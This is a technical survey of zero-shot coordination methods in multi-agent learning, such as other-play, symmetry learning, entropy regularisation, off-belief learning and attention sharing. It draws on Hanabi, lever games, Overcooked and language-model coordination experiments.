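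A team could use a colour hint to mean "play your first card" or, equally well, "discard your first card". No permutation of colours turns one rule into the other, so other-play doesn't average over them, and different runs can settle on different rules. The same applies to conventions about the order of discards or the use of rank hints. Relabelling removes only the arbitrary choices that the designer has listed as symmetries.

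This may explain part of the remaining 8.6-point gap between self-play and cross-play for SAD with other-play. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from a fundamental problem with other-play rather than from poor optimisation, because several policies can be equally good under the objective and still fail when paired with each other. Hu and colleagues overlook this possibility in their proof that other-play is the best training rule for such meetings.

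Cross-play scores also varied with network design. The three agents with the simplest design, one ordinary layer and no bypass, cooperated with each other almost perfectly after other-play. Agents with more complex networks developed more varied strategies and had lower cross-play scores. More flexible networks may be better able to represent elaborate conventions that still work when the colours are permuted. The experiment used only three seeds per design, which is too few to establish how general this pattern is.

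### Scores and ratings with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without any information about the bots. Two people played each deck, one with each bot, to reduce the effect of luck.

People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot, but kept the points they had already scored. On the matched decks, the other-play bot won 15 comparisons, tied 2 and lost 3. If neither bot had an advantage, the probability of the other-play bot winning at least 15 of the 18 untied comparisons would be about 0.004.

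The test does not isolate the effect of other-play, because the bots differed in other ways. The other-play bot was the most compatible of twelve newly trained agents, which covered four network designs and were trained with twice the simulation hardware of the original SAD project. The self-play bot was an agent that project had publicly released. Comparing the other-play bot with the newly trained SAD agents that had the auxiliary task but not other-play would have been more informative.

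The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with partners from other seeds but only 9.15 with people, so its results with similar agents poorly predicted its results with people.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the other-play bot with SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules include common human conventions. Each of 29 people played three games with each bot without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. One participant complained about the other-play bot, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

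The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play bot lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Even the three people who reached 24 points in a game with the other-play bot strongly preferred SmartBot. Siu and colleagues point out that other-play prepares an agent for partners that were also trained to play with agents they haven't met. Human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards, so experienced players may expect a partner to know conventions an other-play agent has never learned.

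A larger experiment further weakened the link between cross-play and human preference. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, paired many kinds of Hanabi agents with one another, then tested eight of them with people. Of those eight, the other-play agent had the highest average score with the varied pool of agents, 16.40. Yet the 241 participants, who each played with two agents, rated its teamwork low. Its ratings were similar to SmartBot's, so the experiment did not reproduce the clear preference for SmartBot found in 2021. Agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that starts from play without conventions, received some of the highest ratings.

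An agent's score with the varied pool had a correlation of only 0.05 with its teamwork rating, which was not statistically significant, and 0.20 with the human team's own score. These figures exclude an agent that moved at random. They cover only seven agents, so they show that cross-play was a weak predictor for this group but don't show that it's irrelevant in general. One possible reason for the low ratings is that the other-play agent sometimes played cards already known to be unplayable. It did so in about 1.2% of its moves in games with other AI agents. People could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable, and 43% of the presses made after an agent played a card followed a play of this kind.

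### Opinions without a shared default

Other-play can also prevent agents from agreeing too easily. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) trained populations of up to 1,000 agents to form opinions about a fact that is either 0 or 1. Some or all of the agents receive a noisy private signal about the fact. In each of 20 rounds, an agent sees its neighbours' previous choices, then guesses 0, guesses 1 or abstains. It earns 0.1 for a correct guess and loses 0.2 for a wrong one. It also receives a conformity reward, averaged over its neighbours, of 0.1 for matching a neighbour's guess and −0.2 for guessing when the neighbour chose differently. A weight α sets how much accuracy counts relative to conformity.

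This is a mixed-motive game because each agent has its own reward and may have to choose between its evidence and its neighbours' opinion. Seier and colleagues therefore changed the objective so that each agent maximises its own expected return, averaged over independent relabellings of all the agents' policies.

Without other-play, agents that value conformity can all guess 0 from the first round. They then agree perfectly without exchanging any evidence, and they are right half the time. Swapping 0 and 1 is a symmetry of the game if the private signals also change from x to 1 − x. Other-play uses this symmetry by randomly giving each agent either the original or the swapped labels at the start of each episode. Two agents that always guess 0 in their own labels now agree only half the time. The average conformity reward from such a neighbour falls from 0.1 to −0.05, so the agents need to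 observe one another before they can reliably agree.

Seier and colleagues tested this on a network of 475 members of the US Congress, based on their interactions on X. Without other-play, a strongly conforming population learned to guess 0 whatever its private signals were. Using other-play only during training did not solve the problem. Agents could still always guess 0 first in their own labels, because the random relabelling turned these into random guesses during training. When the researchers removed the relabelling for evaluation, the whole population converged on 0 again. The corridor robots had the same difficulty, and Seier and colleagues avoided it by relabelling during both training and evaluation.

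Some conventions survived random relabelling. When α is 0, agents gain nothing from accuracy, but their private signals still point towards the same truth on average. A population can therefore coordinate by guessing what their signals indicate or by guessing the opposite, and swapping 0 and 1 leaves both rules unchanged. Seier and colleagues removed the private signals when α was 0 so that the agents had no common evidence to coordinate on.

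Agents could also coordinate by following a leader. On an artificial network of 100 agents, a population with α = 0 learned to let opinions spread outwards from the best-connected agent. The population reached nearly full agreement by the third step, while a simple averaging rule that allowed agents to abstain took ten steps. The agents receive identity numbers that help them tell their neighbours apart. Other-play in this model swaps the guesses but not those numbers.

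## What it means to share no labels

The case for other-play depends on what the designers of separately trained agents can agree on in advance. Hu and colleagues imagined several firms whose self-driving cars will meet in unforeseen traffic. The firms can agree on a learning rule, but they share no names for the task's states, actions and observations. Treutlein and colleagues formalized this "no labels" assumption, which Hu and colleagues had left informal, and found that other-play is not always the best learning rule under it.

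### Relabelled copies of one task

Treutlein and colleagues define a label-free coordination game, in which the players are the designers. For a task D with two agents, it works as follows:

1. Give each designer a copy of D with randomly assigned labels. Every copy numbers its states, actions, observations and agents from 1 upwards, but action 1 in one copy may be action 2 in another.
2. Let each designer run a learning algorithm on their own copy. The result is a joint policy for both agents.
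3. Translate each joint policy back into the labels of D. If several translations are possible, pick one at random.
4. Take one agent from each designer's policy and let the two play D together. Both designers receive the expected return.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the one learning algorithm that earns the most when every designer uses it.

Two copies represent the same task if there is an isomorphism between them. An isomorphism f from D to E matches the agents, the states, and each agent's actions and observations one to one. It meets the same conditions as a symmetry, but between two tasks. For example, the rewards must satisfy R_D(s, a) = R_E(f(s), f(a)). The tasks must also have the same length and matching starting probabilities. A symmetry, also called an automorphism, is an isomorphism from a task to itself.

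Swapping "left" and "right" for only one corridor robot is not an automorphism, because it changes the reward table so that the robots pass when their labels differ. The swap is still an isomorphism, because the old and new tables describe the same corridor.

An isomorphism also translates policies. If agent i in D corresponds to agent j in E, the translated policy f\*π is

(f\*π)ⱼ(a | τ) = πᵢ(f⁻¹(a) | f⁻¹(τ)).

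Agent j converts its history τ into the labels of D, finds what agent i would do there, and converts that action back. As with a symmetry, the expected return stays the same. Treutlein and colleagues prove that any two translations between the same pair of tasks differ only by an automorphism. Choosing a translation at random in step 3 therefore applies a random symmetry to each designer's policy, much as other-play does, except that the two policies come from separate training runs.

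Researchers can usually test an algorithm without the relabelled copies. If the algorithm learns the same way whatever the labels are, its payoff in the game equals its average cross-play score on a single copy. Treutlein and colleagues conjecture that ordinary neural networks learn this way when they start from random weights and receive each label as a one-hot code.

### Player numbers as labels

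Hu and colleagues relabel states, actions and observations but not players, so player 1 always remains player 1. Two robots at a narrow doorway can therefore keep the rule "player 1 goes first and player 2 waits" throughout other-play training. The rule fails if the robots' designers have numbered them differently. Treutlein and colleagues also relabel the players if swapping them leaves the task unchanged. Under the same rule, each robot then gets the "go" role half the time, independently of the other. Exactly one robot goes first in half of the meetings, the same as if each robot had decided by tossing a coin.

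Fixed roles can be worse than a well-chosen random policy. Suppose the robots earn 1 if exactly one goes, lose 1 if both go, and get nothing if both wait. With randomly assigned numbers, the fixed roles earn 1/4 on average. If each robot instead goes independently with probability p, the pair earns 2p(1 − p) − p² on average, which reaches its maximum of 1/3 at p = 1/3.

Training agents by self-play in a modified task can't always reproduce the new objective, because every ordinary Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy without randomness. Treutlein and colleagues instead used a basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

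### The premise that fails

Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is the best rule for designers without common labels. Their proof has four steps:

1. Without labels, a learning rule can't favour one relabelled version of a policy over another, so all versions are equally likely.
2. A partner therefore faces a uniform mixture of these versions, and a learning rule can only choose between mixtures.
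3. Other-play chooses the mixture with the highest return when both players use it.
4. If both designers use other-play, they obtain this return together, and neither can gain by changing to another rule.

The fourth step assumes that only one mixture has the highest return, which is true of the lever game with a single 0.9-point lever. If two mixtures tie, each designer may end up with a different one, and the third step doesn't show how well those two mixtures work together.

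### Repeat or switch

Treutlein and colleagues show such a tie in a game with two players, two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

The players can only guess in the first round, which is worth 0 on average. If they fail to match, nothing determines which of them should change levers, so they guess again and expect another 0. If they do match, they can both repeat the lever they pulled or both switch to the other one. Either rule guarantees a second match. Since they match in the first round half the time, each rule is worth 1/2 over the whole game. If one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail after a first match, so they average −1/2.

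| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Player repeats** | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Player switches** | −1/2 | 1/2 |

Relabelling the levers can't turn one rule into the other, because each relabelling lasts for the whole episode, so pulling the same lever twice is a repeat whatever the lever is called. Both rules therefore maximise the other-play objective. If a learning algorithm produces "repeat" with probability q, the agents of designers who use it score (2q − 1)²/2 on average, which is 0 when the two rules are equally common. In 320 training runs with other-play, 51% of the policies followed one rule and 49% the other.

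Adding levers removes the tie. With ten levers, a pair that has matched can match again by repeating its choice, but not reliably by switching, because the other nine levers are indistinguishable. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language models a similar game with five levers, ten rounds and 1 point per match. Each player saw the levers under its own private numbering. A pair that guessed until its first match and then repeated that choice would average 6.4 points. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast came close to this with an average of 6.1, and pairs of GPT-5.2 exceeded it with 7.2.

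The ten-lever game also shows that a theory can treat too many relabellings as symmetries. In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general method for choosing between equilibria. Treutlein and colleagues point out that this method allows separate relabellings in each round, so players can't use the lever they both pulled as a common reference. Players would therefore guess in both rounds and average −1.6. Under other-play, they repeat their choice after a match and choose at random between the two levers already pulled after a mismatch, and they average −0.7. Treutlein and colleagues hope for a notion of symmetry between these extremes, and Muglich and colleagues have since tried to learn one.

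### Breaking ties with a random network

Designers can avoid clashes between tied policies by agreeing on how to rank them. Treutlein and colleagues call their version of this idea other-play with tie-breaking:

1. Train several policies with other-play.
2. Record many episodes of each policy under random relabellings.
3. Remove the labels from these histories by numbering items in order of appearance. "Left, left" and "right, right" both become "0, 0", while "left, right" becomes "0, 1".
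4. Feed the histories into a neural network with fixed random weights, which turns each history into a number. Average the results for each policy, counting every possible ordering of the players.
5. Keep the policy with the highest average.

The network is untrained, so its ranking of policies is arbitrary, but every designer uses the same weights and so gets the same ranking. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free coordination problem if the ranking always has a unique winner and picks equivalent policies in all relabelled copies of the problem. Designers then get the full other-play value, and none can do better by switching to a different algorithm while the others keep using this one.

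The tests used ten independent runs per game and 20 different random networks. The table gives the average cross-play score by the number of policies each run could choose from. With one policy there is nothing to rank, so the first column shows plain other-play.

| Game | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage lever game | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
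| Asymmetric lever game | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.97 | 2.00 |

A run in the two-stage game picks the wrong rule only if none of its policies follows the rule the network is biased toward. With K policies, the chance of this is about 1 in 2ᴷ, so eight policies are nearly always enough.

### An arbitrary way to avoid arbitrary choices

Treutlein and colleagues reject their own solution as an answer to the original problem. Designers who agree on a random network have adopted an arbitrary convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. Treutlein and colleagues also consider repeating after a match the sensible rule, but only 4 of the 20 networks ranked it higher. Any of the other 16 would have made every designer's agents switch.

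Tie-breaking could still be useful where a central authority can prescribe a ranking to everyone. Designers might also share a natural preference, such as one for simpler policies, that would favour repeating without the need for a random network.

Choosing among the tied policies does not help in the asymmetric lever game, because none of them looks sensible. Two players play three rounds with three levers. In each of the first two rounds, they earn 1 point if both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and lose 1 point otherwise. In the last round, only player 1's choice matters, and they earn 1 point if player 1 pulls lever 3.

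The final task distinguishes the players, so they can use it to assign roles earlier in the game. After a first-round mismatch, they can guarantee a match in the second round if player 1 keeps the same lever and player 2 switches, or the reverse. After a first-round match, they can both repeat or both switch. These choices give four optimal policies, each averaging 2 points: 0 from the first round and 1 from each of the others. Two players whose policies differ in one choice average 1 point together, and those whose policies differ in both average 0.

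Treutlein and colleagues think it is arbitrary to use an unrelated task to decide who changes levers. They would prefer both players to guess again after a mismatch. This earns only 1.5 points, so neither other-play nor any algorithm that is optimal for the label-free problem produces this policy. Even if the extra task is a real difference that both designers can see, it doesn't determine whether the player with the task should stay or move. The training runs differed on this, with player 2 changing levers in about 60% of them.

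A wrong guess matters less in longer games, where players can try again. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a rule for repeated coordination that gives neither player a special role. After a mismatch, each player either repeats its own last action or copies the other player's, with equal probability. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the players need two more rounds on average to match.

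### Sharing ideas but not details

Treutlein and colleagues instead let designers agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not on random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes their own program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen task. This rules out the shared random network but allows a principle such as "repeat what worked".

They acknowledge that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Encouraging agents to explore is an idea, but any program that does so needs a number for how much they should explore. "Prefer the policy whose players' actions are most strongly correlated" sounds like a general principle, and it selects "repeat" in the two-stage game. Yet designers could adopt it solely to break that tie, and it would then serve the same purpose as the random network. Whether a rule counts as an idea may depend on whether independent teams would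 find it plausible without being told to use it, which is hard to define formally.

Later work often uses a condition that is easier to check. Forkel and colleagues describe the goal as compatibility across implementations, and in particular across random seeds of the same implementation. But runs that differ only in their seed share all the code and parameters that Treutlein and colleagues wanted to exclude.

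Hayler and colleagues came closer to the proposal with language models. They gave the models a short set of plain-English principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, for avoiding signals that an equivalent convention could replace and roles that the players could swap. They tested the principles on a version of the cat-and-dog game in which the players lose 5 points for showing the animal, so the safe option scores 5 in total. The principles raised the average score of paired copies of Grok 4.1 Fast from −0.75 to 5, and of GPT-5.2 from 4.5 to 5. Different models paired with each other also began to choose the safe option consistently.

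The same principles lowered scores in a ten-round game of this kind, where partners can work out a code as they play. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 95.8 and GPT-5.2 from 82.7, both to exactly 50, because the agents gave up points to reveal the answer in every round. A principle against arbitrary conventions can thus stop partners from building a useful one together. All the models received the same wording of the principles, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each team put the idea into its own words.

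### Focal points

People often coordinate by using the labels that this theory rules out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York City should meet. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the theory of focal points, which holds that people often choose an option that stands out for reasons beyond its payoff. A famous landmark can be a focal point even if every street corner would work equally well. Hu and colleagues exclude such solutions because these depend on names and shared background knowledge that are not part of the abstract task.

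*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes several ways of finding an answer that stands out. A player may choose the first option that comes to mind, the one most likely to come to the partner's mind, or one that anyone trying to coordinate would find obvious, such as the largest or the only one of its kind. Players can identify an option that is the only one of its kind without using labels. The 0.9-point lever is a focal point in this sense because its reward alone sets it apart.

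Players who share labels can score higher than players who reason without them. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on a small card game in which the first player can use actions A and C to signal card 1 or card 2. Either way of matching actions to cards earns 10 points if both players use it, and a safe action earns 8. Programs written independently by different models nearly always coordinated, because the models matched A with 1 and C with 2 by alphabetical and numerical order. A method that ignores labels would choose the safe action and earn 8.

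But labels can also suggest several answers. In the cat-and-dog game, some models put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off" alphabetically, and so used "on" for cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which gave the opposite code. Translating the animals' names into German also reverses their alphabetical order, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*. In another game, one lever paid 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward. Without labels, only the higher reward would have stood out.

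Partners can also find common ground during an episode. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses what both agents are attending to as a coordination signal, which can help even when the task has no symmetries left to exploit.

Forbidding labels is reasonable when modelling robots from firms that encode the same corridor in unrelated ways, but it is wrong when partners share the meaning of a label and each can expect the other to use it. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road in Britain both know which side is left and that people there drive on it. If the model forbids labels, the drivers can't use this knowledge and have to guess, with an even chance of a collision.

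## When the symmetries are unknown or do not suffice

Other-play can only average over relabellings that someone has supplied. In Hanabi, anyone who reads the rules can list them. Muglich and colleagues note that in larger, less tidy tasks, an automatic search for symmetries can be computationally infeasible. Even with a complete list, agents can still disagree on some conventions, such as whether a colour hint means "play" or "discard", and a shared tie-breaking rule would settle these disagreements only by adding another arbitrary convention. Researchers have since tried several methods that need neither a list of symmetries nor a tie-breaking rule.

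### Expected return symmetries

An ordinary symmetry has to preserve every transition, observation and reward in the task. Muglich and colleagues define an expected return symmetry as a relabelling of actions and observations that only has to turn every optimal policy into another optimal policy. Every ordinary symmetry qualifies, because it leaves all returns unchanged, but other relabellings can qualify too.

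The definition needs one refinement. A deterministic optimal policy never reaches most situations, so a relabelling could scramble its behaviour there without lowering its score. The definition therefore uses Boltzmann policies, which give every action some probability:

π(a | τ) = exp(Q(τ, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(τ, b)/α).

Here Q(τ, a) is the expected return from taking action a after history τ, and the temperature α sets how random the policy is. Let Π\* be the set of Boltzmann policies with the highest self-play return at a given temperature. A relabelling φ is an expected return symmetry if φ(π) is in Π\* for every π in Π\*.

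The two-step game, in which agents score a point at once for matching on action 0 or one step later for matching on action 1, shows how this goes beyond the task's own symmetries. Swapping the actions isn't an ordinary symmetry, but both lead to the same total, so the value of each action is simply the probability that the partner chooses it too. If both agents choose action 0 with probability x, a Boltzmann policy must satisfy

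x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/α)).

For temperatures below 1/2, this equation has two solutions besides x = 1/2. At α = 0.25, for example, the agents choose action 0 either 98% or 2% of the time. The swap turns one of these conventions into the other, so it is an expected return symmetry. Other-play that includes the swap gives both conventions a value of 1/2, which is the average score when agents are paired across runs that each settled on one of the two at random.

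The wider definition ignores a real difference between the actions, the timing of the reward, which designers could use without sharing any labels. If they agreed to prefer earlier rewards, their agents would always score 1. Other-play with the swap does not favor that solution, because it values every policy in this game at 1/2.

### Learning the relabellings

Muglich and colleagues learn these relabellings from trained agents:

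1. Train several self-play policies from different seeds, then freeze them.
2. Pick two actions to swap, and train a neural network to relabel the observations so that the relabelled policies score as highly as possible with themselves.
3. Repeat this for other pairs of actions and keep the relabellings that best preserve the scores.
4. Train new policies with other-play, using the relabellings from step 3.

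Two-player Hanabi has 20 actions and therefore 190 possible swaps of two actions. The researchers tried 64 of these at random and kept the best 11. They then trained another set of relabellings, adding a penalty for those that did not restore the original labels when applied twice and a reward for those that still worked in combination with others. The resulting relabellings were only approximate symmetries, since exact ones would have left the average score unchanged. The original policies averaged 24.04 points, while policies outside the training pool averaged 23.32 after one relabelling and 20.94 after three in a row.

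They were still far more useful than the colour permutations. Each row of the table below covers five agents trained with PPO, each the best of five training runs.

| Training | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| With other-play, 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| With other-play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

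Each agent in the last row learned its relabellings from its own pool of six policies, so the agents did not rely on a common list. They still used conventions. The most compatible agent often used a rank hint to make its partner play the fifth card, and did so more consistently than the best agent trained with colour permutations.

The results were much weaker in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen where two cooks have different information about the orders. The researchers took pairs of frozen policies and learned relabellings of one that raised its score with the other. Other-play with these relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the self-play score from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank by about 144 points, and more than 90% of that came from the drop in self-play.

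Like other-play, the method can't break the tie between "repeat" and "switch" in the two-round game with two levers. The tie disappears with three or ten levers. With three, both players can respond to a mismatch by moving to the one lever that neither has pulled. All five agents in the three-lever experiment recovered exactly the six permutations of the levers. In less tidy tasks, the relabellings depend heavily on which policies are in the pool, and if the pool lacks a common convention, the method may not learn how to translate into it.

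### Rewarding randomness

Another remedy is to raise the temperature. The equation for the two-step game also applies to the corridor robots, and at temperatures of 1/2 or more its only solution is x = 1/2, so the robots can't settle on a side. Forkel and colleagues prove that enough pressure towards randomness has a similar effect in every Dec-POMDP.

The pressure comes from entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. After history τ, the entropy is −Σ_a π(a | τ) log π(a | τ), which is zero if one action is certain and highest if all actions are equally likely. Many training methods already add a small entropy bonus to keep agents exploring, and a coefficient α sets its size. According to the theorem, each task has a finite threshold for this coefficient. Above the threshold:

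- there is exactly one joint policy at which training can come to rest;
- this policy is equivariant under all the task's symmetries;
- training reaches it from any starting point.

A symmetry changes neither returns nor entropy, so it maps any resting point to a resting point. If there is only one, every symmetry must leave it unchanged, so nobody needs to know what the symmetries are. Since every run ends at the same policy, cross-play scores equal self-play scores.

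The theorem assumes that training can adjust the probability of every action after every history separately, and that it follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered ordinary training, with noisy gradient estimates and finite steps. Forkel and colleagues found an error in that part of the proof and now present the result for ordinary training as a conjecture. The theorem does not cover the neural networks in their experiments.

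The form of the bonus also matters. The theorem concerns a bonus that makes the current choice more random. A common alternative, the maximum entropy objective, also encourages agents to reach situations where their later choices can be random. Suppose scoring 2 in the three-action game opened an extra round with ten equivalent actions. Agents would gain entropy by matching on action 1 or action 2, so a larger coefficient would strengthen the incentive to break the symmetry.

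In the original three-action game, runs stopped settling on different conventions once the coefficient passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. Policies just above the threshold are still quite random. At a coefficient of 1.2, the policy at the resting point plays the safe third action with a probability of about 44% and the other two with 28% each, and it earns only 0.69 on average. Forkel and colleagues therefore make each policy deterministic after training by always taking its most probable action, which they call greedification. In this game, the resulting policy always plays the safe action and earns 1. Greedification is justified because, at a resting point, actions with higher expected returns are more probable. It also preserves equivariance as long as ties are broken randomly.

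In Hanabi, a coefficient of 0.05 did best in an initial sweep. The researchers then trained new agents at that value so that a lucky set of runs would not inflate the result. The table compares these agents with ones trained at 0.01, and all of them were made deterministic after training. For five players, the higher coefficient was 0.08 instead of 0.05.

| Players | Cross-play, low coefficient | Cross-play, high coefficient | Self-play, high coefficient |
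|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.48 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.48 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.34 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.32 |

The two-player score beat the previous record of 24.30. A network that processed public and private information separately scored slightly higher with two players (24.46) and raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59.

How much PPO relies on observed rewards versus its own learned predictions of future reward also matters, because errors in those predictions can favour one of two equivalent options. With the coefficient still at 0.05, shifting the balance towards predictions lowered the two-player cross-play score from 24.48 to 16.18, and a further shift lowered it to 7.94. The baseline with the low coefficient is also unstable. In this second experiment, four runs at 0.01 averaged 22.78 in cross-play, compared with 15.45 in the table.

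High entropy fails when an action is good only if the partner is reliable. In the cat-and-dog game, it leads Alice to show Bob the animal when the penalty for doing so is 3 points. When the penalty is 8, showing the animal is still the best equivariant policy and earns 2 points in total. But at entropy coefficients high enough to prevent a private code, Bob guesses too randomly to make up for the penalty, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point. The lever game with one 0.9-point lever has the same problem, because that lever is the worst choice against a nearly random partner. Other-play finds the lever easily because it lets agents become certain about their choice.

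The problem also appeared in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players peek at face-down cards and try to group them by colour. Self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the coefficient was so high that the agents no longer learned to play well, and they still played poorly after greedification.

### A partner's actions and attention

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents hidden codes by changing how agents interpret past actions. Each agent learns to act as if all past actions had been random, while expecting its partner to play well from now on. A random player's hint that a card is green shows only the card's color, not whether to play it, so no private meaning can develop. For a fixed starting policy and a small fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices, the method has a unique solution, and independent runs should all find it. Its agents scored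 20.92 in Hanabi without relying on conventions. The procedure can be repeated, with each new level interpreting past actions as the previous level's play. This adds simple inferences about the partner's intentions and raised the cross-play score to 23.76 by the fourth level. The first level fails where past choices are the only basis for coordination. In the repeated lever game, agents that treat the first round as random have no reason to expect a partner to repeat its choice, so they end up guessing, as Muglich and colleagues point out.

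In some tasks, agents have no basis for coordination until they can exchange information. In the Card Alignment Game from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two agents must pick the same card out of five. They see the cards in different orders and colours, and have seven steps to deliberate before they choose. Other-play stops them from agreeing on "always green" but gives them no other way to coordinate, so they match only by chance, a fifth of the time. Entropy coefficients as high as 100,000 did not help.

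The paper's method, MATE, is based on joint attention, the human habit of following another person's gaze to a shared object. It adds two parts to other-play:

- **A view of the partner's attention.** Each agent's network produces a map of how heavily it weighs each part of its image. At every step, the agent receives its partner's previous map, translated into its own labels.
- **A training target.** An extra term in training rewards an agent for attending to objects that its partner will soon attend to. An object detector identifies the relevant objects, so the agents can't simply agree to attend to an empty corner.

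MATE agents picked the same card 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with partners from other runs. Without other-play, they matched perfectly in self-play but only at chance level in cross-play. Removing either the partner's attention map or the training target also reduced cross-play to chance. Removing the training target is the more informative test, because those agents could still see each other's attention but failed to use it. Plain other-play agents could not see their partner during deliberation, so no training method could have raised their cross-play score above chance.

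In a foraging task where two agents must reach the same apple to collect it, MATE raised the cross-play score from 0.229 under ordinary PPO to 0.446, close to its self-play score of 0.460. The evidence from Overcooked V2 is less clear. MATE had the highest average cross-play score, at 132 points, but high-entropy training scored 125 with a standard error of 14, and other-play scored 117 with a standard error of 11. The agents' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how often they could use each other's attention.

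That experiment also shows how easily a designer can overlook a symmetry. An earlier study reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play in the same kitchen. Most of the improvement to 117 came from centring each agent's image on that agent. With the earlier images, agents formed conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen, and relabelling the ingredients did not disrupt those conventions.

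MATE needs the object detector only during training, but it needs the partner's attention map throughout. A robot from another firm might not produce or share one. The experiments paired only agents trained by the same method and did not include people.

### Tasks that require agents to differ

The methods so far make separately trained agents more alike, which is not enough when a task requires them to do different things. If two robots at a narrow doorway follow the same deterministic policy and receive the same observations, both go or both wait. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves that identical agents in games of this kind can't achieve the best result without randomness. Each agent can draw a random number and send it to the others, and the agent with the highest number goes first. With ten random bits each, two agents draw the same number once in 1,024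 attempts on average. The agents must still agree in advance whether the highest or lowest number wins.

Copies of a language model are an extreme case of similar agents, but Hayler and colleagues found that this similarity did not help them agree on a code. When models playing the cat-and-dog game were told that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the other cases it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it.

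Similarity does more damage when the agents have to divide up work. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B eight targets, such as coloured balls, and ten steps to take them all. The agents chose at the same time and could not send messages. In the competitive setting, an agent took a target only if its partner chose a different one. In the cooperative setting, both had to choose the same target. A mixed setting combined the two rules. One agent was called "Leader" and the other "Follower", but these titles did not specify who should take what.

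The paper's own method, also called Theory of Scene, is a set of instructions that each agent follows before it acts. The agent first works out whether the roles already divide the work. It then decides whether each target requires the agents to work together, split up or take turns. Finally, it derives a plan for the whole team and carries out its own part. For example, both agents might put the balls in the same order, with the leader taking the first and the follower the second. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the team took every target.

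| Instructions | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then act | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

Predicting the partner helped in the competitive setting, but not reliably, because two copies that make the same prediction may respond to it in the same way. The third row uses the coordination-friendly definition from Hayler and colleagues. A rule against conventions that could equally well be reversed also discourages "the leader takes the first ball", the kind of arbitrary choice this task needs.

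Yuan and colleagues tested how much the roles mattered by keeping the Theory of Scene instructions and removing the difference between the agents. They set the models' sampling temperature to 0, so that each model always produced its most likely answer. With identical descriptions, the agents completed 0.7% of competitive episodes, in which they had to separate. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and calling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. The agents completed every cooperative episode in all three conditions.

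Random choice could in principle also have led the agents to different targets. Yuan and colleagues prove that two agents sampling from the same distribution over eight targets will choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they must choose differently with eight, six, four and two targets left, so their chance of success is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. However, the experiment allowed ten steps, within which two agents choosing uniformly among the remaining targets would finish about 98% of the time. The language models without distinct roles succeeded only 11.3% of the time even at a temperature of 1, evidently because their choices remained concentrated on the same few targets. Uniform choice would also work poorly for cooperative targets, where the agents would rarely meet.

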